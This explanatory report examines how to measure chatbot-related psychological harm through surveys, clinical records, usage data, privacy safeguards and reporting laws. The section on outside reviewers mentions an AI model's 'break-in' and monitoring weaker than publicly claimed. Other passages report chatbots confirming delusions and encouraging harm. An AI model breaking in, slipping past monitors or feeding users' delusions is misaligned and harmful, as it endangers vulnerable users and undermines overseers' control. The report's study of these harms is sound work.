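Diel and colleagues also asked the 245 users whether they had ever used a chatbot "in a personal crisis situation". Of the 197 who answered, 121 had, and 82 of those had not found it helpful. A much larger share of young Americans, 92%, found chatbot advice helpful, but the German question was about crises and offered only "helpful" and "not helpful" as answers. The researchers did not define a crisis, and a chatbot that was "not helpful" did not necessarily make things worse.

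The 61% of users who said they had used a chatbot in a crisis is a share of those who answered, and it excludes the 48 who skipped this question. Counting them would lower the share to 49% if none of them had used one in a crisis, or raise it to 69% if all of them had.

The patients' written comments show that help and harm can coincide. One patient described using a chatbot for "self-optimization (losing weight), still ongoing, since I have bulimia". A patient like this might rate the chatbot as helpful for weight loss that would worry a doctor.

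The survey provides little evidence about AI-associated delusions, because only five of the 812 patients had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. The researchers also couldn't check which product people had used. More than a fifth of users didn't name one, and the question gave ChatGPT as its example, which may have prompted some people to name it.

### Why surveys fail for rare harms

If 0.1% of adults have suffered serious harm from a chatbot, a survey of 5,000 adults would include about five true cases. If 1% of the other respondents answer yes because they misread the question, click at random or are joking, they would add about 50 false reports.

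Even if all five people who were harmed answer honestly, the reported rate is 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate, and about ten of every 11 people who said yes were never harmed. Careless respondents create the same problem of false alarms that companies' classifiers have.

A larger sample doesn't correct for careless answers. With 50,000 respondents there would be about 50 true cases and 500 false ones, so the margin of error would be smaller but the estimate would still be about 11 times too high. Careless answers matter much less when the behaviour is common. If 20% of people use chatbots for support and 1% of the others wrongly say they do, the result rises only to 20.8%.

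Careless answers can also create false trends and false risk factors. If the share of mistaken answers rises from 1% to 1.5%, the number of reported cases in the example rises from 55 to 80, with no change in actual harm. People who tick yes to everything will report chatbot harm, drug use and a recent arrest, which makes the three look related.

Pew removed only seven interviews from its February survey for poor quality, which suggests that careless respondents are much less common in its panel than in many opt-in panels. Seven is still more than the five true cases in the example.

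### The people who don't answer yes

Other errors make the count too low. People forget minor episodes, for example, but they also often place older events in the past year when a question asks about that period. In the German clinic, the question about use in the past three months offered "once" as its lowest answer, so a patient who had last consulted a chatbot the year before had no correct option.

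People also withhold information from surveys. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* invited people to describe what they tell AI, and one respondent objected to being asked to "put it here for somebody to read on a survey". Teenagers in Pew's surveys may withhold even more, since Pew recruits them through their parents.

Some people can't answer a survey. Bowen Wan died a few days before Pew's February survey began, and someone in hospital that week could have missed it too. People who still believe what a chatbot told them may honestly answer that it has done them no harm. We can't assume that these missed harms cancel out the careless answers, because nobody knows the size of either.

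### 185 accounts of harm

Most people who fill in a long form about psychological harm set out to report it. For *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (September 2026), Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London analysed responses to a form on the Human Line Project's website from August 2025 to February 2026. They screened 237 responses and removed duplicates, blank forms and accounts with too little detail. Of the 185 they kept, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners.

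Pairs of clinicians coded the accounts, and a third rater settled disagreements. The raters ultimately judged that delusions were present in 102 accounts. The pairs had initially agreed on whether delusions were present 70.8% of the time, for a kappa of 0.52. That is only moderate agreement, and the researchers suggest that short accounts written from memory often don't reveal how firmly someone held a belief.

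Some of the other codes are less reliable. The clinicians judged that 45% of the accounts described a new mental illness, but kappa for this code was only 0.35, so the figure is poor evidence that chatbots often make healthy people ill. The raters agreed 93.5% of the time on harm to others, but kappa was only 0.27 because such harm was so rare that chance alone would produce almost as much agreement.

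Four accounts, each from someone other than the user, reported the user's suicide. The researchers couldn't confirm these deaths or anyone's diagnosis. The form also asked "What is the type of harm caused?" and when users felt the conversation had "switched", whereas a neutral survey would first have to ask whether either had happened. These questions are a reasonable way to collect details from people who have come forward to report harm, but a bad way to find out how many people in the general population have been harmed.

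### What users and their relatives notice

The biggest difference between the two groups was in isolation, which the raters found in 84.4% of relatives' and other second-hand accounts but only 30.5% of users' own, a gap of 54 points. Other differences were much smaller, and some ran the other way:

| Coded as present | Users' own accounts | Accounts by others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
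| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Loss of home | 9.5% | 8.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the form. Users and relatives could both tick "isolation" in a list of 14 options, but only relatives also had to answer a separate question about whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships. People generally report far more of something when asked about it directly.

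The two groups also described different people. Users who wrote about themselves had a median age of 30, compared with 38 for the people described by others, and were much more likely to have used Character.AI. Differences in severity probably don't explain most of the gap. The researchers point out that relatives may be more likely to report severe cases, but we would then expect relatives to have reported many more hospital admissions, and the two rates are almost the same.

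Affected people and those close to them can notice different harms. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night may not feel isolated, while their partner sees them skip meals and ignore friends. Loss of insight, meaning that a person doesn't recognise that they are ill, is hard to self-report, whereas a hospital stay is obvious to everyone. If researchers survey only the affected people, they will therefore probably undercount gradual withdrawal more than events with a specific date and place.

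Relatives also miss things. Only one of their 90 accounts described a chatbot encouraging harm, compared with 20 of the 95 by users, presumably because relatives had rarely read the conversations. Parents may not even know that their teenager uses chatbots. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers used them, but only about half of parents thought that their teenager did.

The best way to measure the difference would be to ask the user and a relative the same questions about the same person. Morrin's two groups don't allow this comparison because their accounts aren't matched pairs.

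### Checks that help

The most useful check for a rare harm is to follow up with everyone who answered yes. In the example above, interviewers would have to contact only 55 of the 5,000 respondents. They could ask what happened, when, with which product, and whether any messages or medical records survive. Someone who answered yes carelessly will usually be unable to describe an incident. Interviewers should also contact some of the people who said no, because otherwise they would correct only the errors that make the rate too high.

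Researchers can estimate how common careless answers are by including a question to which almost nobody could truthfully say yes, like the one about nuclear submarines. They can also ask about concrete events, such as missed work or a hospital stay, before mentioning AI, which makes it harder for people to guess what the researchers are looking for. Giving random halves of the sample different wordings of the same question would show how much of a result depends on the wording.

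To guard against careless answers, Pew also shows some respondents the options from "helps a lot" to "hurts a lot" and others the reverse, so people who always click the first option should split about evenly between the two ends. Among chatbot users, 3% answered that chatbots helped their relationships a lot, and 6% answered "hurts a lot". If careless clicks are evenly split, they account for at most about 3 of those 6 percentage points, so at least half of the "hurts a lot" answers probably reflect what people believe.

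### Surveying the same people again

The two surveys of 12- to 21-year-olds questioned different people, so they can't show whether any individual started using chatbots, stopped, or got worse. If 10% of users reported severe loneliness in both March and September, they might be the same people, or half might have recovered while an equal number became lonely. A longitudinal survey can show which happened because it asks the same people the same questions several times.

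Heavy chatbot use can be a symptom of illness, so it matters which came first, and surveying the same people repeatedly helps show this. Diel and colleagues cite earlier research in which depression predicted later problematic chatbot use. With repeated surveys, researchers can compare people who were equally depressed at the start and see whether the heavier users got worse, although other differences between them could still explain the result. If researchers also linked the answers to usage data, people wouldn't have to remember how much they used a chatbot.

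Surveying the same people repeatedly also reveals some mistakes. If someone says in March that a chatbot has harmed them, and in September that none ever has, they either changed their mind about the cause or answered carelessly at least once. Frequent surveys give people less time to forget what happened.

The main weakness of panel surveys is that people drop out, and those who become seriously ill may be the most likely to leave. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each participant at the start to name a relative whom the researchers may contact, and by checking death records for people who stop answering. They would still need a very large panel to study the rarest harms. If a harm affects one person in 1,000 each year, a panel of 5,000 would include only about five new cases a year, even if nobody dropped out.

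## Who can see each kind of evidence, and what does privacy prevent?

A survey researcher can keep every answer confidential and still publish a useful percentage. Chat logs and medical notes are harder to share, because the details that make them convincing can also reveal whom they describe. Access to the six kinds of source therefore varies a great deal:

| Source | Who holds the raw material | Who may examine it | On what terms | What the public sees |
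|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The user or the user's family, and the company | Anyone the user or family chooses | Consent | Excerpts, or percentages from a study |
| Press cases and incident databases | Reporters and the people they interviewed | Editors, and experts whom the reporters consult | Promises to sources | The article, or a short entry that links to it |
| Clinical records | Hospitals and clinics | Treating staff and approved researchers | Patients' consent or a legal waiver | Case reports without names, and counts |
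| Usage data | The AI company | Its own staff, and outsiders it invites | A contract, often with a right to redact | Percentages and summaries |
| Litigation | The two sides and the court | Lawyers, their experts and the judge | A protective order | Complaints, rulings and unsealed exhibits |
| Surveys | The research team or polling firm | The team, and sometimes other researchers | Respondents' consent | Percentages, and sometimes a file of anonymous answers |

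AI companies have a conflict of interest over usage data, because they decide who can search it for harm their own products may have caused. A hospital that searches its notes for harm involving chatbots has much less to lose from what it finds.

### Removing names does not remove a life story

De-identification means removing names and other details that could reveal who a record is about. It works fairly well for a list of blood pressure readings, but badly for conversations in which people describe their jobs, families and illnesses over several months.

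A rough calculation shows why. If the details are independent of one another, then

expected matches = population × share with detail 1 × share with detail 2 × …

Suppose an anonymous log comes from a city of a million adults, and the user mentions being a nurse (1 adult in 50), being 34 (1 in 50), having twins (1 in 60) and having grown up in Poland (1 in 40). If these details are independent, the expected number of people who match all four by chance is about 0.17, so anyone who finds a match has very probably found the user. Real details are not fully independent, but a long log contains hundreds of them.

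This has already happened with much thinner records. In 2006 AOL, then a large internet provider, published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, replacing each name with a number. New York Times reporters soon identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Readers can also connect anonymous accounts of chatbot harm with each other. The psychiatrists who treated Ms. A. and the newspaper that apparently interviewed her both left out her name, but her job, her ADHD medication and her dead brother were enough to match the two accounts.

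Logs also expose people who never used the chatbot. A user may describe a husband's affair or a colleague's drinking, or paste in a friend's messages to ask what they mean. In one group of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found users getting complete romantic messages to send, with timing instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Those conversations may well include the other person's replies. The user can agree to share the log without the other person being asked.

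In the summer of 2025, many ChatGPT users learned that search engines could index conversations they had shared. This could happen if they had ticked a box to make the chat discoverable when creating a share link. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some of them about very private matters. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option and worked to get the pages out of search results. But 404 Media then reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations, and OpenAI had no way to recall that copy.

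A collection of conversations that users shared online is appealing as evidence because no company selected them, but users still chose which ones to share. Ticking a box when sharing a conversation is weak evidence that a user understood strangers would read it. A researcher who quotes a distinctive sentence may also make the original page easy to find.

### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also lose control of its data by going bankrupt. Character Technologies went bankrupt in October 2026 and put the Character.AI platform up for auction, including users' chat histories. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), 42 attorneys general filed an objection on 23 November. They said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company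 had linked each chat to a user profile, an IP address and, for users it had flagged, a risk score.

The attorneys general opposed terms that would let the buyer refuse requests to delete data and pass the data on to others. Yet the company's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that promised testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

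The company disputes this. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says that the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, is not a data buyer and will keep the platform running, so users' information has to move with it. The bid was worth over $32 million. Accounts and data belonging to users under 18 will not transfer, which meets one demand from the attorneys general. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the company describes what the buyer intends and the objection concerns what the contract would allow.

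Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman at the states' urging. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder only after learning that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it. Hearings on the sale were due on 7 and 8 December.

The risk scores may be the most valuable part of the data for research on harm, because they could show which users the company thought were in danger, and perhaps when. An investment firm that buys the business can acquire these scores, but a psychiatrist has no right to see them.

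Keeping minors' data out of the sale protects their privacy, but those records are also evidence about a product that families accuse of harming children. The company's announcement leaves open whether it will keep or delete them. Courts can order a party to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, but a family that does not yet know what happened may ask too late. Giella notes that users can export their data or delete their accounts. Exporting the log before deleting an account preserves a copy for anyone who might need it later.

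### What each protection costs

Hospitals often withhold small counts because a neighbour might recognise the only patient in a district with an unusual delusion. The Danish researchers who found 38 possible cases of chatbot harm could not publish any category with fewer than five patients or describe individual cases.

A reader can still work out part of what the researchers hid. The three published categories account for 22 patients, which leaves 16 for the other seven. The researchers listed the categories from largest to smallest, with mania first among those seven. Mania must have had three or four patients, because if it had only two, the seven categories could hold at most 14. That is harmless here, but if the researchers also published tables by age or year, the same kind of subtraction could expose one person. Privacy officers therefore often hide more numbers than the basic rule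 requires.

Danish law prevents the researchers from sharing the notes, so nobody outside the team can check their judgments. The criteria were broad, and a critic might reject some of the 38 cases. Hiding small counts also affects rare harms most, because all their counts are small. Pooling data from several regions would help by raising the counts in more categories above five.

Clio, the tool behind Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, protects users by showing analysts only groups. Tamkin and colleagues described the method in *Clio* (2024):

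1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description, for example of what the user wanted, with instructions to omit identifying details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary for it, again without private details.
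4. The system discards groups that are too small, and a further automated check removes summaries that might still identify someone.
5. Analysts browse the remaining summaries and see how large each group is.

In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that it can sort conversations by topic, but weaker evidence that it can find an unfamiliar kind of harm. If the minimum group size were 20 and a chatbot had told 12 people to stop taking the same medicine, those conversations might be merged into a larger group about medication or left out of the results.

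Readers also can't check a summary against the messages behind it. The description of the romantic scripts mentions timing instructions, probability assessments and "psychological manipulation tactics", which might all come from one alarming conversation or from many milder ones. Sharma and colleagues lightly edited such summaries for length, and privacy restrictions kept the researchers from following any user across several chats.

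A secure research room lets approved researchers work with individual records without taking them away. They log in to a controlled computer system and run their analysis, and staff check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers have long used such rooms. OpenSAFELY, in England, goes further. Researchers write code using dummy data, and the system runs it on patients' real records, which the researchers never see.

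For chat logs, a room would let a second team repeat the first team's count, which no outsider can do with a Clio summary. Someone would still have to read conversations to judge whether a reply encouraged a delusion, so the room would only limit how many people see private material. The company would probably also choose which data to load, and the researchers might never notice if it left out deleted chats or one product.

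Data donation avoids the company's control over access, because users can export their own account data and give it to whomever they like. Moore and colleagues received some of the 19 logs they studied through an online form in which every question was optional, and others from the Human Line Project. The Project obtained consent and had identifiers removed before the researchers saw the logs, and it passed on no demographic information.

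Those steps protected the donors but made verification harder. Without a donor's name, a researcher can't ask a hospital for records or watch the person download a fresh copy of the logs. Moore and colleagues could partly make up for this because journalists had investigated the events in some participants' logs before referring them. The public can check even less. The team released its coding tool and the labels that a language model had given the messages, so outsiders can recalculate the percentages but can't check the labels against the logs.

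### Who can compel a report?

Companies mostly decide for themselves who can see the evidence, but some governments now require reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. China's rules require companies to report "illegal content", which is not the same as harm to a user.

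In Europe and the United States, these are the main powers that could produce evidence about chatbots:

| Rule | Who must answer | What they provide | In force | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Reports of serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | No duty to publish |
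| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Data for approved research on systemic risks | Access to non-public data since October 2025 | Researchers must publish their results |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Reports of "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days | Since January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
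| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services | Law since January 2026, reports from July 2027 | Yes, the state must post the data |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | Answers about effects on children and teenagers | Issued September 2025 | Only what the FTC decides to publish |

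Suppose an adult in France dies after a chatbot advises them to stop taking a medicine. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers an incident that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice agreed to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15 days. These deadlines start only when the company learns of its model's involvement, and most families have no reason to tell it.

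If the same adult died in California, none of the American rules in the table would clearly require a report, so the family would have to sue. SB 53 covers catastrophes (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and a few other events, such as losing control of a model. SB 243 covers referrals related to suicide, and the FTC's orders concern minors.

The AI Act also has a reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. A general chatbot that gives medical advice would often fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

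The counts published under SB 243 will need careful reading because the law doesn't require companies to report how many users or conversations they had, or how many cases they missed. The public won't be able to calculate rates from them alone, and a company that failed to detect any suicidal messages would report zero.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers a right to data, but only for services that the Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, and the Commission said it was considering designating it. Even after designation, a company might argue that its duty to share data covers the search function and not a private conversation about grief. The Act is easier to apply to chatbots inside large social platforms, and in January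 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under it into how X had deployed Grok.

Through its orders, the FTC can get internal information that no researcher would, including how companies test for harm to children. But its findings may take years to become public. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

### Learning from incidents or punishing them

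Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. They compare designs along seven dimensions, which fill the left column here. Applying them to four systems gives roughly this picture:

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | AI Incident Database | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly accountability | Mainly accountability | Learning | Learning |
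| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, to a regulator | Developers and the public, to a state emergency office | Anyone, to volunteer and staff editors | Pilots and other aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security and rights | Safety and security | Safety and rights | Safety |
| Stage | Harm | Mostly harm | Harm and near misses | Hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
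| Reporter's identity | Known to the regulator | Known to the state if a developer reports | Public or anonymous | Confidential, then removed |
| What follows | Regulatory action | Yearly summary, possible penalties | Public entry | Public database and safety alerts |

They mainly argue that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. American aviation deals with this by separating the jobs. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA, which has no power over them, collects the voluntary reports and can promise confidentiality.

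NASA's staff can phone a pilot for more details before they remove the pilot's identity from the report. After that, nobody can ask the pilot another question. People in aviation accept this loss of verification because a report of a confusing runway sign is useful even if nobody can prove exactly what happened, but the same arrangement would work poorly for deciding whether a chatbot caused a death.

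Chatbots also have no obvious equivalent of the pilot who reports a near miss. A pilot knows that two planes nearly collided, but a user who ignores dangerous advice may never realise it was dangerous. The conversation is in the company's logs, and a safety employee may have read it. An AI version of the aviation system would therefore need to protect employees who report, and companies would need some assurance that a voluntary report wouldn't immediately be used against them in court. That assurance could deprive injured families of useful evidence.

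Pesticide monitoring is a better model for sharing the work. Wei and Heim describe a network in which farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and several agencies contribute information, because no single group sees the whole harm. Clinicians, coroners, relatives and companies could report chatbot harms in the same way. But if a mother, a psychiatrist and a company all report one case, somebody has to recognise that the reports are about the same person. That would be very difficult if every identifier were removed before the reports arrived.

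Wei and Heim note that existing independent databases often lack the information needed for learning and have little support from industry or government. Some developers give users no way to report harm, and some reporting forms don't record what the harm was.

### Reviewers inside the company

A company can instead show confidential material to a few outsiders. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, drew on this kind of access. The report it reviews deals with whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, not with distressed chatbot users, but the review is still a useful test of what public evidence leaves out.

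METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring and unable to discover the mistake. They still can't examine the examples, so they have to trust METR's reading of them.

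Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. The criticism they published is some evidence of independence. But a veto can create selection bias, because the public would never learn of a review that a company blocked. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they depended on what its staff chose to include.

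METR obtained better terms for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it. In a related assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

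Giving outsiders access can also improve a company's own search for incidents. Anthropic found a fourth break-in by Claude while gathering transcripts for METR. Outsiders who run their own tests don't depend on the company's search. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, published an incident from its testing of another Claude model, and Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts too.

More outsiders may soon gain access to evidence held inside AI companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to form internal safety teams and announce timetables for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee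 meet by then to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the listed commitments mentions harm to users or publishing the auditors' findings. Both omissions could matter more than the hiring date. An auditor could, for instance, measure the precision of OpenAI's classifier for possible psychosis and publish the result without identifying anyone.

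### How much should companies share?

Medical regulators combine reports from many manufacturers and look for patterns that no single company would see. Researchers who want shared data on chatbot harms can point to this as a precedent. Without such data, Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's percentages to other companies' users. With a shared system and common definitions, researchers could also learn whether a dangerous kind of reply occurs in one product or in all of them.

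Privacy is a strong reason to refuse to share conversations. Someone who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts didn't volunteer for research, and neither did the relatives they mentioned. The indexed share links show that a release can be impossible to reverse. People who expect strangers to read their chats may also stop confiding, which could deprive some of them of support and would leave researchers with less truthful data.

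Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding totals than for withholding individual records. The figures missing from OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, such as its classifier's precision, would reveal nothing about any one person if the groups are large. A company might have commercial or legal reasons for withholding these numbers, but it can't reasonably cite users' privacy. Detailed tables fall between the two. A count of users with delusions in a large country is safe to publish, but a count by town, age and type of delusion may not be.

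The hardest request to meet is for data linking conversations to later events, such as hospital admissions. A chatbot company's totals can't show these links, and removing all identifiers makes linking impossible. The best solution is probably to ask users for consent. A company could invite a random sample of users, some flagged by its classifier and some not, to let an independent body link their logs to their medical records. Including unflagged users would also provide the comparison group that the study of 19 donated logs lacked.

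Most people would probably decline, and those who were still deluded might decline more often than others. But the company already has flags for everyone it invited, so it could publish totals for those who agreed and those who declined, without anyone having to read the second group's conversations. If 3% of those who declined had been flagged for possible delusions, against 1% of those who agreed, the linked records would probably understate the problem.

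## Can the sources together show that an AI system caused harm?

Several sources that agree are more convincing than one, as long as they measure the same thing and didn't get their information from each other. Three sources report rates close to 0.07%, but they measure different things. In the Danish psychiatric records, 38 of 53,974 patients (0.070%) had notes compatible with harm from a chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of conversations with Claude as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

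### Three percentages that only look alike

The match is a coincidence, because each figure counts something different:

| | Danish records | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.070% | 0.07% | 0.076% |
| Share of | Psychiatric patients | Active users | Conversations |
| Period | 33 months | One week | About one week |
| What counts as a case | Staff notes compatible with harm of any psychiatric kind | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in what the user writes | Replies that confirm delusions or supply made-up information |

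The two figures no longer agree when they are converted to a common unit. If 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, the share who did so at some point in 33 months could range from 0.07%, if they were the same people every week, to about 10%, if they were different people every week. If the average Claude user has ten conversations a week, 0.076% of conversations could involve between 0.076% and 0.76% of users.

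The same sources contain figures that don't match. Delusions were the main problem for only 0.020% of the Danish patients, OpenAI flagged 0.01% of messages, and Sharma and colleagues found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. Each source reports several numbers, so anyone looking for a match has a good chance of finding one. For example, Bergson and colleagues wrote that their figure of 0.013% of patients "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Only the 0.01% is close to their figure, and it is a share of messages, not of people.

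Confirmation would require using two methods to count the same thing in the same people. For example, clinicians could interview a sample of ChatGPT users without knowing which of them OpenAI's classifier had flagged.

### One person, seven pieces of evidence

Sources can also agree because they describe the same people. The Human Line Project helped recruit participants for the study of 19 donated chat logs, and some of those participants had already appeared in the news. The project also collected the 185 written accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, and its founder co-wrote that paper. *DelusionEval*, a chatbot test described below, uses 18 people's logs from the same collection as the 19-log study.

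The same person could therefore appear in seven pieces of evidence: a newspaper story, an entry in an incident database, a lawsuit, the log study, two later analyses of the same logs, and an account on the Human Line form.

Literature reviews can make cases harder to count. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* numbers its cases, but "Case 13" is itself a review of 36 cases from the media, and "Case 14" is a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT's clinical uses, so the highest case number is not the number of patients.

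To count people, researchers need a list with one row per person and a column for each source, showing whether it mentions that person. They can match rows by age, country, product, month of onset and outcome, and then ask the sources about likely duplicates. Where privacy rules forbid sharing names, the sources can use a shared secret key to turn each person's name and date of birth into a code. Matching codes then reveal duplicates without identifying anyone. The list should also record how each source found the person, because a support group and a newspaper that refer people to each other don't find them independently.

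Overlap between sources makes cases harder to count but is very useful for verifying them. Bowen Wan's chat log and blood test are strong evidence together because they concern the same woman.

### Estimating the cases nobody reports

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many turn up in the next. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases are missing from every list:

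estimated total = (people on list A × people on list B) / people on both lists

Suppose newspapers have described 100 people harmed by chatbots and clinicians have described 80, with 8 people on both lists. The clinicians have then found 8% of the people in the newspapers. If they have also found 8% of everyone else who was harmed, their 80 people are 8% of the total, which is 1,000.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. With chatbot cases, it often does. A newspaper article may lead readers to a support group, which then introduces them to researchers and other reporters. If people in the news are five times as likely as harmed people in general to be on the second list, the overlap will be 40 instead of 8, and the estimate will fall to 200, a fifth of the true number. Lawyers who tell clients not to speak to researchers reduce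 the overlap, which raises the estimate. With an overlap of only 2, the estimate would be 4,000.

Even lists that never exchange names can overlap too much, because deaths and long hospital stays are more likely than milder harms to reach every kind of source. Some people have almost no chance of appearing on any list, such as someone who lives alone and still believes what the chatbot told them. If researchers fail to recognise the same person on two anonymous lists, they will undercount the overlap and their estimate will be too high.

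With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of these connections, but they still have to make an assumption about people who aren't on any list. With the existing sources on chatbot harm, the result would depend mostly on that assumption.

### Five tests of cause

Cause is fairly easy to establish for some AI harms. If a lawyer admits to copying a citation from ChatGPT and the cited case doesn't exist, the source of the error is fairly clear. The cause of psychosis is much harder to establish because there are many possible causes and it often develops gradually. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how chatbots might feed delusions, concludes that no reported case has established that AI use caused someone's delusions. Five tests common in medicine help show why.

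**Did the chatbot use come first?** The 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's report had been messaging a chatbot for three months when she arrived at hospital, and had been sleepless and confused for a week. Given that order, the chatbot could have affected her, but she also had a fever and cold symptoms, and bipolar disorder, her later diagnosis, can begin with subtle changes months before a first episode. Shah and Morrin's patient had taken several drugs before he began his conversation with ChatGPT, so the conversation can't have started that sequence of events, though it may have made the episode worse.

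Studies of groups can test more systematically whether chatbot use or poor mental health comes first. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on mental health harms and found one study in which poor mental health predicted later problematic chatbot use, but not the reverse. That study was about dependence, so it may not apply to psychosis, but it is a good reason not to assume that heavy use comes first.

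**Does more use lead to more harm?** In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, counts conversations of thousands of messages among the real risks of chatbots. But people who are becoming manic may also write more, so the illness could be causing the heavy use.

Sharma and colleagues found a pattern resembling a dose effect. The more vulnerable, attached or dependent a user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs or actions. But the same AI model rated both the user and the conversation from the same text. If it mistook fiction for a real crisis, it could easily overstate both the user's vulnerability and the danger of the replies.

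**Does the harm stop when the use stops, and return when the use resumes?** This is a standard question about drug side effects. Investigators can rarely answer it in chatbot cases, because doctors tend to give antipsychotic drugs and restore sleep at the same time as the patient stops chatting. Ms. A.'s relapse also coincided with several other changes.

Researchers could test whether restricting chatbot use helps patients recover, though they could not ethically send a recovered patient back to a sycophantic chatbot to see what happens. Shah and Morrin suggest exploring care plans that restrict chatbot use during acute psychosis. If hospitals offered such a plan to a random half of their patients who use chatbots heavily, and that half recovered sooner, this would be good evidence that chatbot use prolongs psychosis, but much weaker evidence that it starts psychosis.

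Drugs, infection, bereavement or family history could also explain a harm that seems to come from a chatbot. Lost sleep is another rival explanation if the person was already sleepless when they opened the app, but it is part of how the chatbot does harm if the chatbot keeps them up all night. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing a mental illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake. A researcher who compared only people with equal amounts of sleep would remove this effect from the results and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was harmless.

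**Do similar people who don't use chatbots fare better?** Bergson and colleagues compared three groups of patients, but they formed the groups partly by whether chatbot use seemed to have made the patient worse. Their comparison can show which patients seem vulnerable, but not whether people who use chatbots become psychotic more often than people who don't.

Suppose that a better study found 60 new cases of psychosis a year per 100,000 heavy chatbot users, and 40 per 100,000 among people who were alike in every other relevant way. The share of the users' cases due to chatbots would be

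(rate with chatbots − rate without) / rate with chatbots = (60 − 40) / 60 = 33%

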